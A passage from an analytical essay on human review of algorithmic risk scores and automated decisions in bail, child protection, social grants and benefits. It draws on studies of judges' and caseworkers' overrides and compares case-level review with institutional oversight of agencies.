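In many US courts, judges deciding on bail see a score that predicts whether a defendant, if released before trial, will miss a court date or be arrested again. The judges are free to ignore the score and often do, so their overrides are better evidence about staff judgement than those of the Polish counsellors, who had reason to fear trouble if they overruled their tool.

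In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied such judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges' decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, and because a strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one regardless of skill. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the defendants whom lenient judges released give some indication of how similar defendants detained by strict judges would have behaved. The researchers used these patterns to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, while releasing the same share of defendants as each judge did.

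On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, and their decisions were also fairer. As *Man and machine* notes, the sample contained only 62 judges, so this group was about six people.

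The stronger and weaker judges overrode the score about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also overreacted after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, becoming more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. In a survey, the stronger judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker ones attached more to demographic factors such as race. Both groups had similar years of experience, but the stronger judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

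This is the best evidence that freedom to overrule a tool is not enough. It depends on extrapolating to defendants whom most judges detained, although the researchers got similar results with several methods and definitions of misconduct. They also judged bail decisions only by misconduct, which is fair in a city where the law requires judges to consider nothing else.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on sentencing in Virginia, where judges at first changed their sentences in response to a risk tool but later relied on it less. The judges also considered factors other than the risk of reoffending, such as the defendant's age, so a judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than the score suggests may still agree that he is likely to reoffend.

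A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, provided much more favourable evidence about human judgement. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed interim data from the trial, which randomly determined whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score calculated from a defendant's age and criminal history. The judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit. Seeing the assessment increased the judge's agreement with its recommendation by about 5.6 percentage points, but did not significantly improve the accuracy of the decisions. The judge still went against the recommendation in roughly 30 per cent of cases. The researchers found that always following it would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, because more people who would not have offended would have faced cash bail. They found that replacing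 the judge with a large language model would also have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people, so they tested only how well each ranked defendants by risk. In Dane County, the tool's recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions, and much of their disadvantage came from recommending unnecessary bail. A tool can rank people well and still be too harsh, so a judge who ranks them less well may improve the outcome simply by being more lenient. The Dane County trial also involved a single judge, who may have resembled the six best judges in Angelova and colleagues' study. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a later randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in Utah, to develop a better score for judges to consult.

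Public pressure does not appear to improve judgement. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual habits soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. The judges had the same legal powers throughout, so the election changed what they were willing to do without improving their choice of cases.

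### Call screeners and a miscalculated score

Allegheny County's child-protection hotline offers a rare test of whether staff notice that a real tool has gone wrong. A call worker hears the allegation, looks up the family's records and decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending someone to investigate. Since August 2016 the worker has also seen a score from 1 to 20, produced by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses statistical models trained on past cases to estimate each child's chances of entering foster care and of being reported to the hotline again. It displays the highest score for any child in the family.

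The county added a rule for the highest scores. If the foster-care score for any child is 18 or more, the report gets a "mandatory screen-in" flag. The worker can still close the report without an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

Then, for some families, database queries wrongly returned zeros for facts such as previous contact with child welfare services, so the screen displayed the wrong score. After the county discovered and disclosed this fault, De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with what staff had done in 11,802 reports.

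Staff had not followed the scores blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, but only around 30 per cent of the rest. After investigating, the county offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15 per cent of the others, which suggests that staff were right to treat them differently. They had avoided errors of omission by noticing signs of danger that the tool had missed.

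Staff did less well with false alarms. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports that carried the mandatory flag and 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake, so they were somewhat more willing to resist a wrong flag but still usually followed it. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalysed the data in a longer paper with the same main title. They found hints that the wrong flags had led staff to investigate families unnecessarily, but there were only 41 such reports, too few for a firm conclusion.

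Both explanations could account for those 41 reports. The flag marked the family as high-risk and also required staff to ask a supervisor before closing the report. The data don't show whether a worker who investigated believed the flag, or doubted it but decided that an argument with her supervisor was not worth the trouble.

The study has other limits. The fault did not affect scores at random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from the features of a case whether its score had been distorted, so families whose risk was underestimated may have seemed more dangerous for reasons unrelated to the missing data. Most of the distortions were also small. The recalculated score is a better prediction, but it does not show what was happening in the home.

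Still, staff had some advantages. They could hear the caller and open the original records, which contained the history the tool had lost. Many had screened calls for years without a score. Fogliato and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well, which is Bainbridge's worry about fading skills. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), which examined the same hotline, found no evidence that more experienced workers compensated better for the errors. Judges' years on the bench also made no visible difference in the bail study.

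The racial gap in investigations stayed the same after the tool arrived, although the tool acting alone would have widened it. Staff investigated 68 per cent of reports involving Black children and 59 per cent of other reports before, and 62 and 53 per cent afterwards. According to Fogliato and colleagues, automatically investigating the highest-scoring reports, at the same overall rate, would have produced figures of 66 and 51 per cent.

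The Allegheny workers and the bail judges may differ more in the errors they faced than in talent. The hotline's scores were wrong because facts were missing, and staff could look those facts up. The bail judges were mostly trying to improve on a sound forecast by intuition. This is an inference from two studies in different places, but it fits the distinction between discovering a fact and predicting the future.

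### What trials of child-protection scores add

Newer trials suggest that child-protection staff can use a score well while keeping full discretion. Grimon and Mills (2025) ran one, described in *Better Together?*, with 4,681 reports of alleged maltreatment. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could also consult a score predicting the child's removal into foster care, and they did so in at least 73 per cent of those decisions. Hospital admissions for injury later fell by 21 per cent among the children in that group, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

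Notes from the staff's discussions suggest that the score spared them from searching through old records, so they could focus on what it could not show, such as a recent change in the household. They did not simply send investigators to the children with the highest scores. The benefits were greatest in complicated cases. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score for some of the referrals. With a score, they arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest risk, changed little for the others, and saw fewer new reports of maltreatment.

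These results count against the claim that people are bound to misuse a tool. But both trials compared staff who had a score with staff who did not, so they measured what the score adds to human judgement. The case for human review depends on whether staff who may overrule a tool do better than the tool acting alone. Grimon and Mills could not include an algorithm-only group in their trial for legal and practical reasons, so they estimated how one would have performed. They concluded that staff with the tool would probably have outperformed both the tool alone and a rule forcing them to investigate high scores. This estimate is encouraging evidence for discretion, but it is weaker than the trial result itself.

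A study of caseworkers' conversations gives a less flattering picture. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. Teams discussed each family first, then looked at the risk score if they had access to one, and then made their final decision. The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed a team's mind, and no statistical link between scores and decisions.

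When a score matched their view, caseworkers took it as confirmation and moved on. The researchers never saw anyone question such a score. Caseworkers dismissed scores in the middle of the range as useless. When a score contradicted them, they usually looked for reasons it was wrong. One team closed a report despite a score of 19 because the family's problems "are from the past".

Some of these reasons were good, because the tool used only historical records and could not take account of the injury or divorce that had prompted the call. Others were guesses. Teams often expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records. The teams had received three hours of training, but some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know what the score meant.

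These caseworkers had the power to overrule the tool, and they plainly did not defer to it. It is harder to say whether they judged badly, because Eiermann and colleagues did not check how the children fared. Ignoring a weak tool is sensible, but the teams habitually examined only the scores they disliked, so they would miss cases where they agreed with the tool and both were wrong. The study covers one county soon after the tool was introduced, and the staff knew about the cameras.

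### Errors that reviewers may not see as errors

In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiments, professionals tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Someone with those priorities may recognise that a recommendation is discriminatory and still accept it because it suits the business, so being better at spotting discrimination would not change the decision. The experiments are only indirect evidence about public agencies, though, since benefits officers have different duties and no profits to protect.

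With language models, staff may not agree on what a correct output is. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that wanted to know why some families stayed in its care system for so long. They used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to mark the caseworkers' notes relevant to the activities in the family's service plan, then compared its answers with their own hand-assigned labels. They did not test officials using the model.

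The model did best on short, simple cases. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.60 for short cases and 0.40 for long ones. In the long cases, the model marked 47 per cent of the irrelevant notes as relevant. It also missed relevant notes, for example when it failed to connect a hospital's initials and a form number with a plan for mental health treatment.

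A caseworker checking these results would find the most errors in the longest files, where each error takes the most reading to confirm. Sometimes reading would not be enough. In one case, the plan called for separated parents to see a mediator, but they quarrelled so much that the caseworker reluctantly mediated herself. Moon and colleagues had to ask their co-authors at the agency whether her notes counted as progress on the plan. A manager might say they did not, since mediation was outside her job, but caseworkers often do such things to build trust with a family. A caseworker who overrides the tool in a case like this may be disagreeing about what the job is, and a study that scored the override as right or wrong would miss that.

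### Training people, and asking them to judge first

Training is the usual remedy. Green accepts that it reduces some kinds of automation bias, but he cites research in which the bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to check the machine. The effect of training probably depends on what it teaches. A lecture on the dangers of trusting computers may only make staff object more often to right and wrong outputs alike, which quickly becomes harmful, as the arithmetic shows. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching weaker judges to look at the information that stronger judges use, such as a defendant's finances when setting bail. An agency could do the same only if it first found out which of its staff make good overrides, and seniority would be a poor guide to that.

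Practice at deciding cases without the tool may matter more than training in how to use it. If Allegheny's workers coped with wrong scores because they could read raw records, an agency should maintain that skill by having staff decide some cases unaided. This would take time that the agency probably bought the tool to save.

Another remedy is to have staff record their own judgement before they see the tool's. Researchers call this a *cognitive forcing function* because it makes people think about the case before they can rely on the tool. Green considers it promising, while Fogliato and colleagues describe the results of such methods as mixed. The Douglas County meetings show a possible drawback, since teams there reached a view first and then defended it against the score. Judging first may stop staff from learning from correct outputs as well as from following wrong ones.

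The procedure might work better if a caseworker whose own answer differs from the score had to open one record he had not yet read before deciding. That would direct effort to cases where at least one of the two answers is wrong. It would still miss cases where the caseworker and the tool make the same mistake.

Changes to the screen could make checking less tedious. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to review an AI system's marks for two exercises with 41 student answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to check where they knew the system was weak, or to focus on borderline marks. They also wanted to compare notes with other reviewers. The workshops collected experiences and design ideas, so they cannot show whether any of these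 approaches catches more errors.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Records of overrides usually show what staff did, but not what they thought. A worker who accepts a wrong score may have believed it or may have kept her doubts to herself. Without knowing which, researchers cannot tell whether she judged the score poorly or lacked the power to correct it.

An agency could test this view with a few hundred old files whose correct outcomes auditors have established. Caseworkers would see each file with the tool's output and privately record whether they thought the output was right, with a guarantee that no manager would read the answer. They would then make the official decision. A random half of the caseworkers could override the tool with one click. The others would have to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval for each override.

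If lack of power is the main problem, the private answers will be mostly sound in both groups, but staff who need approval will act on few of them. Making overrides easy will correct many errors and spoil few right decisions. If poor judgement is the main problem, the private doubts will be unreliable, and easier overrides will lead to more changes but leave accuracy the same or worse. A further group should make decisions without recording private answers, because writing down an opinion may alter how people decide.

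Existing tools allow only partial tests of how the freedom to reject a score affects decisions. Allegheny's approval rule applies at a score of 18, but Fogliato and colleagues rejected the method of comparing families just above and just below a cut-off, because the tool's inputs change in steps and families on either side may differ in important ways. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied another US county, where a technical problem meant that child-protection staff could see a score in morning sessions but not in the afternoon. Comparing those sessions helps show how seeing a score affects decisions, but staff differed in their access to the score, not in their freedom to reject it.

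The files should include different kinds of error. Staff may turn out to be reliable at catching factual errors, such as wages counted twice, but unreliable when they disagree with a prediction. The agency could then let caseworkers correct a record on their own authority but ask them for more evidence before they overrule a prediction.

The trial would also have to last for months. Staff who have learned that their objections change nothing may stop looking for errors, and in a short test they would seem to have poor judgement when the cause was years without the power to correct the tool. If their private answers became more accurate after some time with easy overrides and prompt repairs, the agency would know that it had taught its caseworkers to stop looking for errors and had been wrong to blame them.

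## The view that responsibility belongs with the agency, not the reviewer

An agency that ran such a trial would learn whether its caseworkers need more authority or better judgement, but not whether it should have bought the scoring tool. Green thinks governments should check that earlier decision, and that asking staff to review outputs draws attention away from it. He calls his alternative *institutional oversight*, meaning checks on an agency's choice to use a tool rather than on single outputs.

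### What the promise of review does

Green starts from the evidence that people oversee algorithms badly. If they do, a law that requires review won't reliably prevent harm, but it still lets ministers and agencies point to the reviewer when someone asks whether a tool is good enough to use. As a result, agencies adopt tools that should have met resistance. When one of these tools causes harm, the official who accepted its output is the obvious person to blame, although leaders and vendors chose its design and purpose. Detroit's police chief, for example, blamed investigators for a wrongful arrest that followed a false facial recognition match.

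Austria's Public Employment Service used both parts of this defence for its algorithm, which was meant to guide help to jobseekers. It praised the algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it a "second opinion" that staff would review.

Green also objects to treating frequent overrides as a sign of good oversight. Some regulators advise counting a tool's decisions as solely automated if staff agree with it too often. Green replies that an agency should repair or withdraw a tool that staff must often override. His argument is convincing for a tool that is simply inaccurate, but less so for one that handles ordinary cases well and leaves unusual ones to staff, which is roughly how the child-protection teams in Grimon and Mills's trial used their score.

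That trial and the one in Dane County weaken the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on that claim. Even if perfect reviewers ensured that police facial recognition picked out the right people, that wouldn't satisfy critics who object to the surveillance itself. Green expects that better review would make such a tool harder to oppose.

His evidence on how the promise of review affects adoption is weaker. He quotes officials and courts who relied on that promise but does not compare agencies that did and did not promise review. An agency short of money might have bought the same tool either way.

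### A score that may not decide anything

The court case Green examines most closely is that of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, but he said he drove it only afterwards. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and cited a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, Loomis argued that the report violated his right to due process, either because he could not challenge a company's secret formula or because the formula took gender into account.

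In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence because the sentencing judge had independent reasons for it and would have imposed it without the COMPAS score. The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, provided that a list of concerns about the tool accompanied the score and that the score did not determine whether a defendant went to prison or how severe the sentence was.

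Green finds a contradiction in this. The justices hoped that risk scores would improve sentencing, but scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them. If judges may use a score only when they would have passed the same sentence without it, there is no reason to show it to them.

The court could answer that "determine" means "settle on its own". A judge could then weigh the score together with the offence and the defendant's record, and the score could change the sentence without breaking the rule. But this doesn't explain the result for Loomis, whose appeal failed because the score had made no difference. It also requires judges to know how much a score has influenced them, and people in the simulated sentencing experiments described earlier didn't know this. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes the law professor Christopher Slobogin, who expected that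 a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely, other things being equal.

Green thinks the justices should have asked whether COMPAS was accurate and fair enough to influence a sentence at all, because a judge's discretion could not make the tool more accurate or fair.

### Justify the tool, then ask permission

The alternative has two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report justifying both the tool and the human review that will accompany it. The report must show that the tool does not cross a "red line", a use that governments should ban however accurate the software is. Green counts police facial recognition as one such use.

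The agency then assesses how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the tool. Trust depends on tests and has little to do with how staff feel about the software. The tests must show that the tool is accurate and fair at this task, and outsiders must be able to examine its code and training data. The standard is higher when an error would do more harm. Green combines the two assessments roughly as follows.

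| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | People mostly or wholly decide; the tool assists only where research shows a benefit | People decide without the tool |
| **More trustworthy tool** | The tool mostly or wholly decides | People mostly or wholly decide; the tool assists only where research shows a benefit |

In the rent example, comparing declared wages with payroll records needs little discretion, so a well-tested tool could do it almost alone. Deciding whether to pay a woman whose former partner controls her bank account needs a great deal of discretion. The agency gave both tasks to the same caseworker and offered him the same score for each. Writing the report might have led managers to separate the two tasks.

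Under Green's proposal, an agency must test people and a tool together before launch if they will share a decision. He suggests cheap online experiments with members of the public, followed by laboratory tests with the staff who will use the tool. The agency may go ahead only if the tool improves people's decisions and they can do the checking it expects of them. After launch, it must keep monitoring, for instance for racial differences in how staff override the tool. The agency has to show evidence that review works, and must assume that it doesn't until then. None of the policies Green surveyed required this kind of testing before launch.

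In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and waits for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology. Under a 2018 ordinance, a city department must report on the proposed use and its effects, and the council discusses the report at an open meeting and votes on whether to allow the use. For state and federal agencies, Green would extend the procedure for making US regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and explains how its final version responds to them.

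That procedure can be very slow. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes a revision of the US air quality standard for fine particles that took three years to change one number. Officials had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. An agency that had to go through this for every tool might keep its old software long after it should have replaced it.

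### A fault that no caseworker could repair

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 and now pays R370 a month to adults aged 18 to 59 with little or no income. An automated system vets applicants using fixed rules rather than machine learning. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks each applicant against government databases, including tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records. It also asks banks how much money has entered the applicant's account that month, and refuses anyone whose deposits exceed R624.

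Suppose a man with no income receives R700 from his sister to buy medicine for their mother. The bank reports the deposit accurately, the software correctly compares it with the R624 limit, and he is refused the grant. An official who rechecked his case under SASSA's reading of the regulations would find no error, because the fault is in that reading, which counts every deposit as income. Paying him anyway would be only a case correction and would leave the reading unchanged.

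The databases caused a different problem because they could still list people long after they had left a job or college. Applicants with the right papers could have corrected such errors, but the regulations barred them from submitting new evidence on appeal. A 2021 analysis that the claimants cited in court suggested that the system was wrongly rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that the claimants now put the database error rate at 33 per cent and say that 99 per cent of appeals fail. A tribunal that may look only at the original information will usually reach the original answer, so the high failure rate does not prove that the refusals were right.

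Changes to the rules had larger effects than any reviewer could have. Between March and April 2022, the government tightened the criteria and cut the income limit from R595 to R350, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. After the civil society organisation Black Sash took it to court, the government raised the limit to R624, matching the food poverty line at the time.

On 23 January 2025, in *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa ruled largely in favour of a think tank and the campaign group #PayTheGrants. He found that the regulations behind the database and the bank checks were unconstitutional and invalid, as were the online-only application process and the ban on new evidence in appeals. He defined income as money received regularly from work, business or investments, so the sister's R700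 would not count. He also ruled against the income limit and the value of the grant, and ordered the government to plan increases.

Two of Twala's findings particularly support Green's view. He concluded that the government persisted with the bank checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money. If so, better reviewers would have been working against the system's purpose. He also did not see official discretion as the cure, and objected to giving officials "unfettered discretion" over people's constitutional rights when the bank and database results conflicted.

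In *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley argues that governments must monitor automated decisions to make sure they meet constitutional requirements. He does not take the ruling to mean that such decisions are inherently unlawful.

The ruling may be overturned, as Twala gave the government leave to appeal in March 2025 (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that the court had not given judgment by 25 November.

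At the hearing, which Damons (2026) covered in *South Africa*, counsel for SASSA said that there were about 15 million people on the system and that requiring human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". He accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have their information corrected. Scale is a serious objection to reviewing every case by hand, because at five minutes each, 15 million reviews would take 1.25 million hours every month, or the full working time of nearly 9,000 officials. But changing what counts as income doesn't require an official for each applicant, although it could require more money for grants.

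### Who could check the agency

Green says more about what an agency should prove than about who has the skill to check that proof. An internal audit unit could start soonest because it already has access to the contract, the data and the staff. It could have found the doubled wages before launch by running the payroll rule on old rent claims, but it works for the managers who want the tool.

US inspectors general work inside the agencies they investigate, but they are more independent because they report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. They can only recommend changes. National audit offices are more independent still, though they usually examine a programme once it is running. Poland's audit office could call the profiling of unemployed people ineffective but had no power to shut down the software.

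A central body for high-impact systems could have that power. It could refuse to approve a tool, and it might notice when several agencies bought software with the same fault. It would also need many auditors. Caputo cites a federal inventory of 3,611 AI uses, 445 of them high-impact. If each audit took a team three months, ten teams would need more than eleven years to audit every high-impact use once.

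Keeping a regulator independent would also be a problem in the United States. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended Congress's ninety-year-old power to protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. A new federal AI regulator would therefore probably answer to the same president as the agencies it was checking. The Government Accountability Office avoids this problem because it works for Congress, but it does not license software.

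A small team of auditors can find more errors if it chooses its files well. Suppose 10,000 rent claims include 41 with doubled wages, and the tool flags 1,000 claims, including all 41. Auditors who read 200 of the 10,000 claims at random have a 44 per cent chance of seeing none of the 41. If they read 200 of the flagged claims instead, that chance falls to about one in 10,000. They would still need to read some unflagged claims to find cases like the forged tenancy agreement that scored 12.

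Caputo suggests that each agency keep a file on every AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Judges would then give weight to an agency's decisions if it had audited the system against set standards. One audit could support thousands of decisions, whereas the cost of case review rises with every claim. But an audit certificate could become the same empty reassurance that Green sees in human review, especially if the agency picks the auditor.

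A body that works in one government may also fail in another. Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, synthesised 21 empirical studies of how public bodies put principles for responsible AI into practice, to explain why similar measures succeed in some places and fail in others. They found that similar measures set off different mechanisms in different settings, and that the outcomes matched the principles to varying degrees. They attribute these differences to how a measure is embedded in an organisation, tensions between power and expertise, and the relationship between trust and transparency.

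The US agencies that Kawakami and colleagues studied had this kind of tension between leaders, who chose the tools, and frontline staff, who knew the families. The synthesis does not compare institutional oversight with case review, but it gives a reason to expect that the same two-stage process would change decisions in one agency and produce only paperwork in another.

### Good arguments for bad tools

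Agencies are practised at writing justifications, so public review needs people who can contradict them with evidence. South Africa's Treasury told the High Court that bank checks were an invaluable reform, that no other method could prove income as reliably, and that appeals would deal with mistaken refusals. Most readers of a pre-launch report would have found this reasonable, but Twala could counter it with sworn statements from people the system had refused. Before launch, there are no refused claimants to provide such evidence, though trial runs on old files could supply some of it.

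Elected bodies can also knowingly approve a harsh tool. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, such as failing to decide openly how to weigh efficiency against equity. An auditor can find a doubled payslip, but whether someone should lose a grant because of a gift from a sister is a political question. Voters who want to spend less may answer it as the Treasury did, and claimants would again have to rely on the courts.

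Santoro agrees that reviewing outputs addresses effects rather than causes. But he thinks audits and one-off approvals also come too late, and he wants agencies to build limits into a system before they use it. Vendors would have to demonstrate those limits to win the contract. His opinion piece argues largely from the example of an imaginary city and offers no evidence that this design works.

Approval can also become outdated. Caputo would require a fresh process whenever an agency changes its model substantially, which would have applied when the Polish ministry quietly adjusted its formula in 2015. This requirement would not have helped with South Africa's income limit, which became stricter without being changed because it stayed at R624 while the food poverty line rose to R760 by 2023.

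Someone must still be able to correct individual cases. In *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026), Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa argue that without human review the grant system fails to capture the context of informal livelihoods. A street trader's deposits may be mostly money she owes her supplier, and the software can't detect that even with a fair definition of income. Green does not want to abolish human review, but he points out that a right to review after the decision relies on people who have already been harmed to ask for help. Many won't know how. The High Court's order addressed both the system and individual cases by striking down the checks and letting claimants apply in person and bring new evidence to an appeal.

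### Comparing the two kinds of oversight

The case for institutional oversight rests mainly on examples of tools that went wrong without it. To show that it works better than case review, researchers would need to compare agencies with similar tools and budgets.

A government could recruit 40 local councils that were about to buy software for checking benefit claims. Half, chosen at random, would spend the money on caseworkers with the time and authority to override the tool. The others would spend it on testing before launch, public approval and a unit that could suspend the software. Both groups would keep the same appeals process. After a year, assessors who didn't know which group a council belonged to would decide a random sample of its claims again. The sample would have to include claims that nobody contested, because successful appeals are a poor measure of error where almost no appeals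 succeed.

In the earlier arithmetic, staff with more authority corrected 240 of 500 wrong outputs, so testing before launch would have to prevent more than 240 to do better on its own. If a successful test would prevent 400, testing has to succeed more than 60 per cent of the time.

Fewer wrong decisions and faster repairs in the second group would support Green. Longer reports with the same number of errors would suggest that councils had only learned to write justifications. Some councils in that group would probably reject their software. Researchers should keep them in the comparison and count the mistakes their caseworkers make without it and the weeks their claimants wait, because leaving these councils out would hide the harm caused by rejecting a useful tool.

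## Whether to review the riskiest cases first

Whichever group of councils did better in such a trial, both would still have more outputs than staff could check. Careful checking is slow, and no agency could afford it for every output of a busy tool. In Targeted Case Review, a programme run by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), agents check whether people are receiving the right amount of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), each agent completed about one review a day in 2024–25. Over three years DWP spent around £358 million on 1.15 million reviews, or roughly £310 each.

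The usual answer to limited review time is *riskiest-first review*, which means first checking the uses or cases where an error is most likely or would do the most harm. But agencies use the word "risk" for several things. An agency may rank its AI uses by the harm they could do, and review a tool that stops benefits more closely than one that sorts office mail. It may rank a tool's outputs by how likely they are to be wrong. Or it may rank citizens by how suspicious they look.

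To find the tool's mistakes, an agency can rank the tool's uses or outputs by risk, since ranking citizens helps it find the citizens' mistakes instead. In the rent example, the caseworker opened the woman's file because her score of 82 made her look suspicious, not because anyone had a particular reason to doubt the score.

### Ranking people: the Universal Credit test

DWP is testing an AI model that selects Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says staff will make all decisions, but researchers have warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants. When the National Audit Office examined the programme in 2025, DWP was choosing claims by simple rules or at random, without machine learning.

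Once DWP has selected a claim, an agent gives the claimant two weeks to provide evidence. If she misses the deadline, DWP may suspend her payments. The agent then interviews her by telephone and passes the claim to the counter-fraud team if he suspects fraud. In a carefully worded answer of 22 October 2026, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister said that DWP does not use AI or machine learning to "refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That can be true even if a model chooses whom to review, because an agent makes any referral that follows.

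The agent is a human reviewer, but he reviews the claimant rather than the model. When he finds nothing wrong, he has in effect identified a false alarm, and DWP can count those. He never sees the claims that the model did not flag. If a woman's claim looks unremarkable and she receives £40 a week too little, she will stay underpaid however carefully he works.

The older rules produced many false alarms. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) records 1,149,940 completed reviews by March 2025, of which 21 per cent found an incorrect claim, including cases where DWP was underpaying people. The other reviews, about 906,000, found nothing to correct.

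It is hard to tell whether those rules find more errors than random selection would. In 2024–25, targeted reviews found errors in 20 per cent of claims, while DWP's random sample for its annual statistics found them in 24 per cent. DWP told the National Audit Office that the two figures are not properly comparable, because the random exercise counts errors as small as 10p and the targeted reviews look for larger ones. According to DWP's own equality analysis, targeting found about 12 percentage points more error. The programme also reviews some claims at random to look for new types of error. Comparing those with the targeted claims would be a better test, if agents apply the same threshold to both.

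A false alarm can harm the person selected. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose first review lasted from August 2024 to July 2025. DWP started another less than three months later, although it is supposed to wait at least six. It apologised, restarted that review in March 2026 despite a warning from her GP about her mental health, and began another in November. An independent complaints body has twice upheld her complaints. There is no sign that an AI model picked her claim, and the first review did lead DWP to demand nearly £2,000 back. But a ranking based only on the money recovered would ignore the effect of repeated reviews on the claimant.

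DWP has more experience with a different machine-learning model, which has flagged suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit since 2022. The National Audit Office reports that DWP found it about three times better at identifying fraud risk than random selection. The model also referred people aged 45 and over and non-UK nationals more often than the fraud later confirmed in those groups justified. Age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by equality law that DWP had enough data to check. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* also lists disparities by relationship status and reported illness across this model and several pilot tools.

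Caseworkers still approve legitimate requests after reviewing them, with a median delay of one day. This review therefore protects people from a wrongful refusal, but it does not spread the burden of being checked more fairly. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, DWP put the model's direct savings at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected.

### Ranking uses: impact levels and "high-impact" AI

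Governments rank uses of AI so that the tools that could do the most harm face the strictest rules. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, for example, has four impact levels. Before launching a tool, a federal agency answers a questionnaire about the decision, the data and the people affected, and the total score sets the level. The levels range from I, for decisions with little impact and usually brief, reversible effects, to IV, for decisions with very high impact and lasting, irreversible effects. A tool may decide without an official's direct involvement only at Levels I and II.

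The US memorandum that governs federal agencies has only one category, "high-impact", and whether a tool belongs in it depends on whether the tool's output is a principal basis for a decision or action. A tool in that category needs staff training, a route of appeal, and an assessment of its effects on privacy and civil rights.

In both countries, the agency that wants the tool does the initial classification, and a higher classification means more work for it. The agency can get a lower one without lying. The benefits agency in the rent example could describe a month's delay in paying rent as brief and reversible, which is technically true, but a tenant evicted during that month might describe the harm on the questionnaire as lasting.

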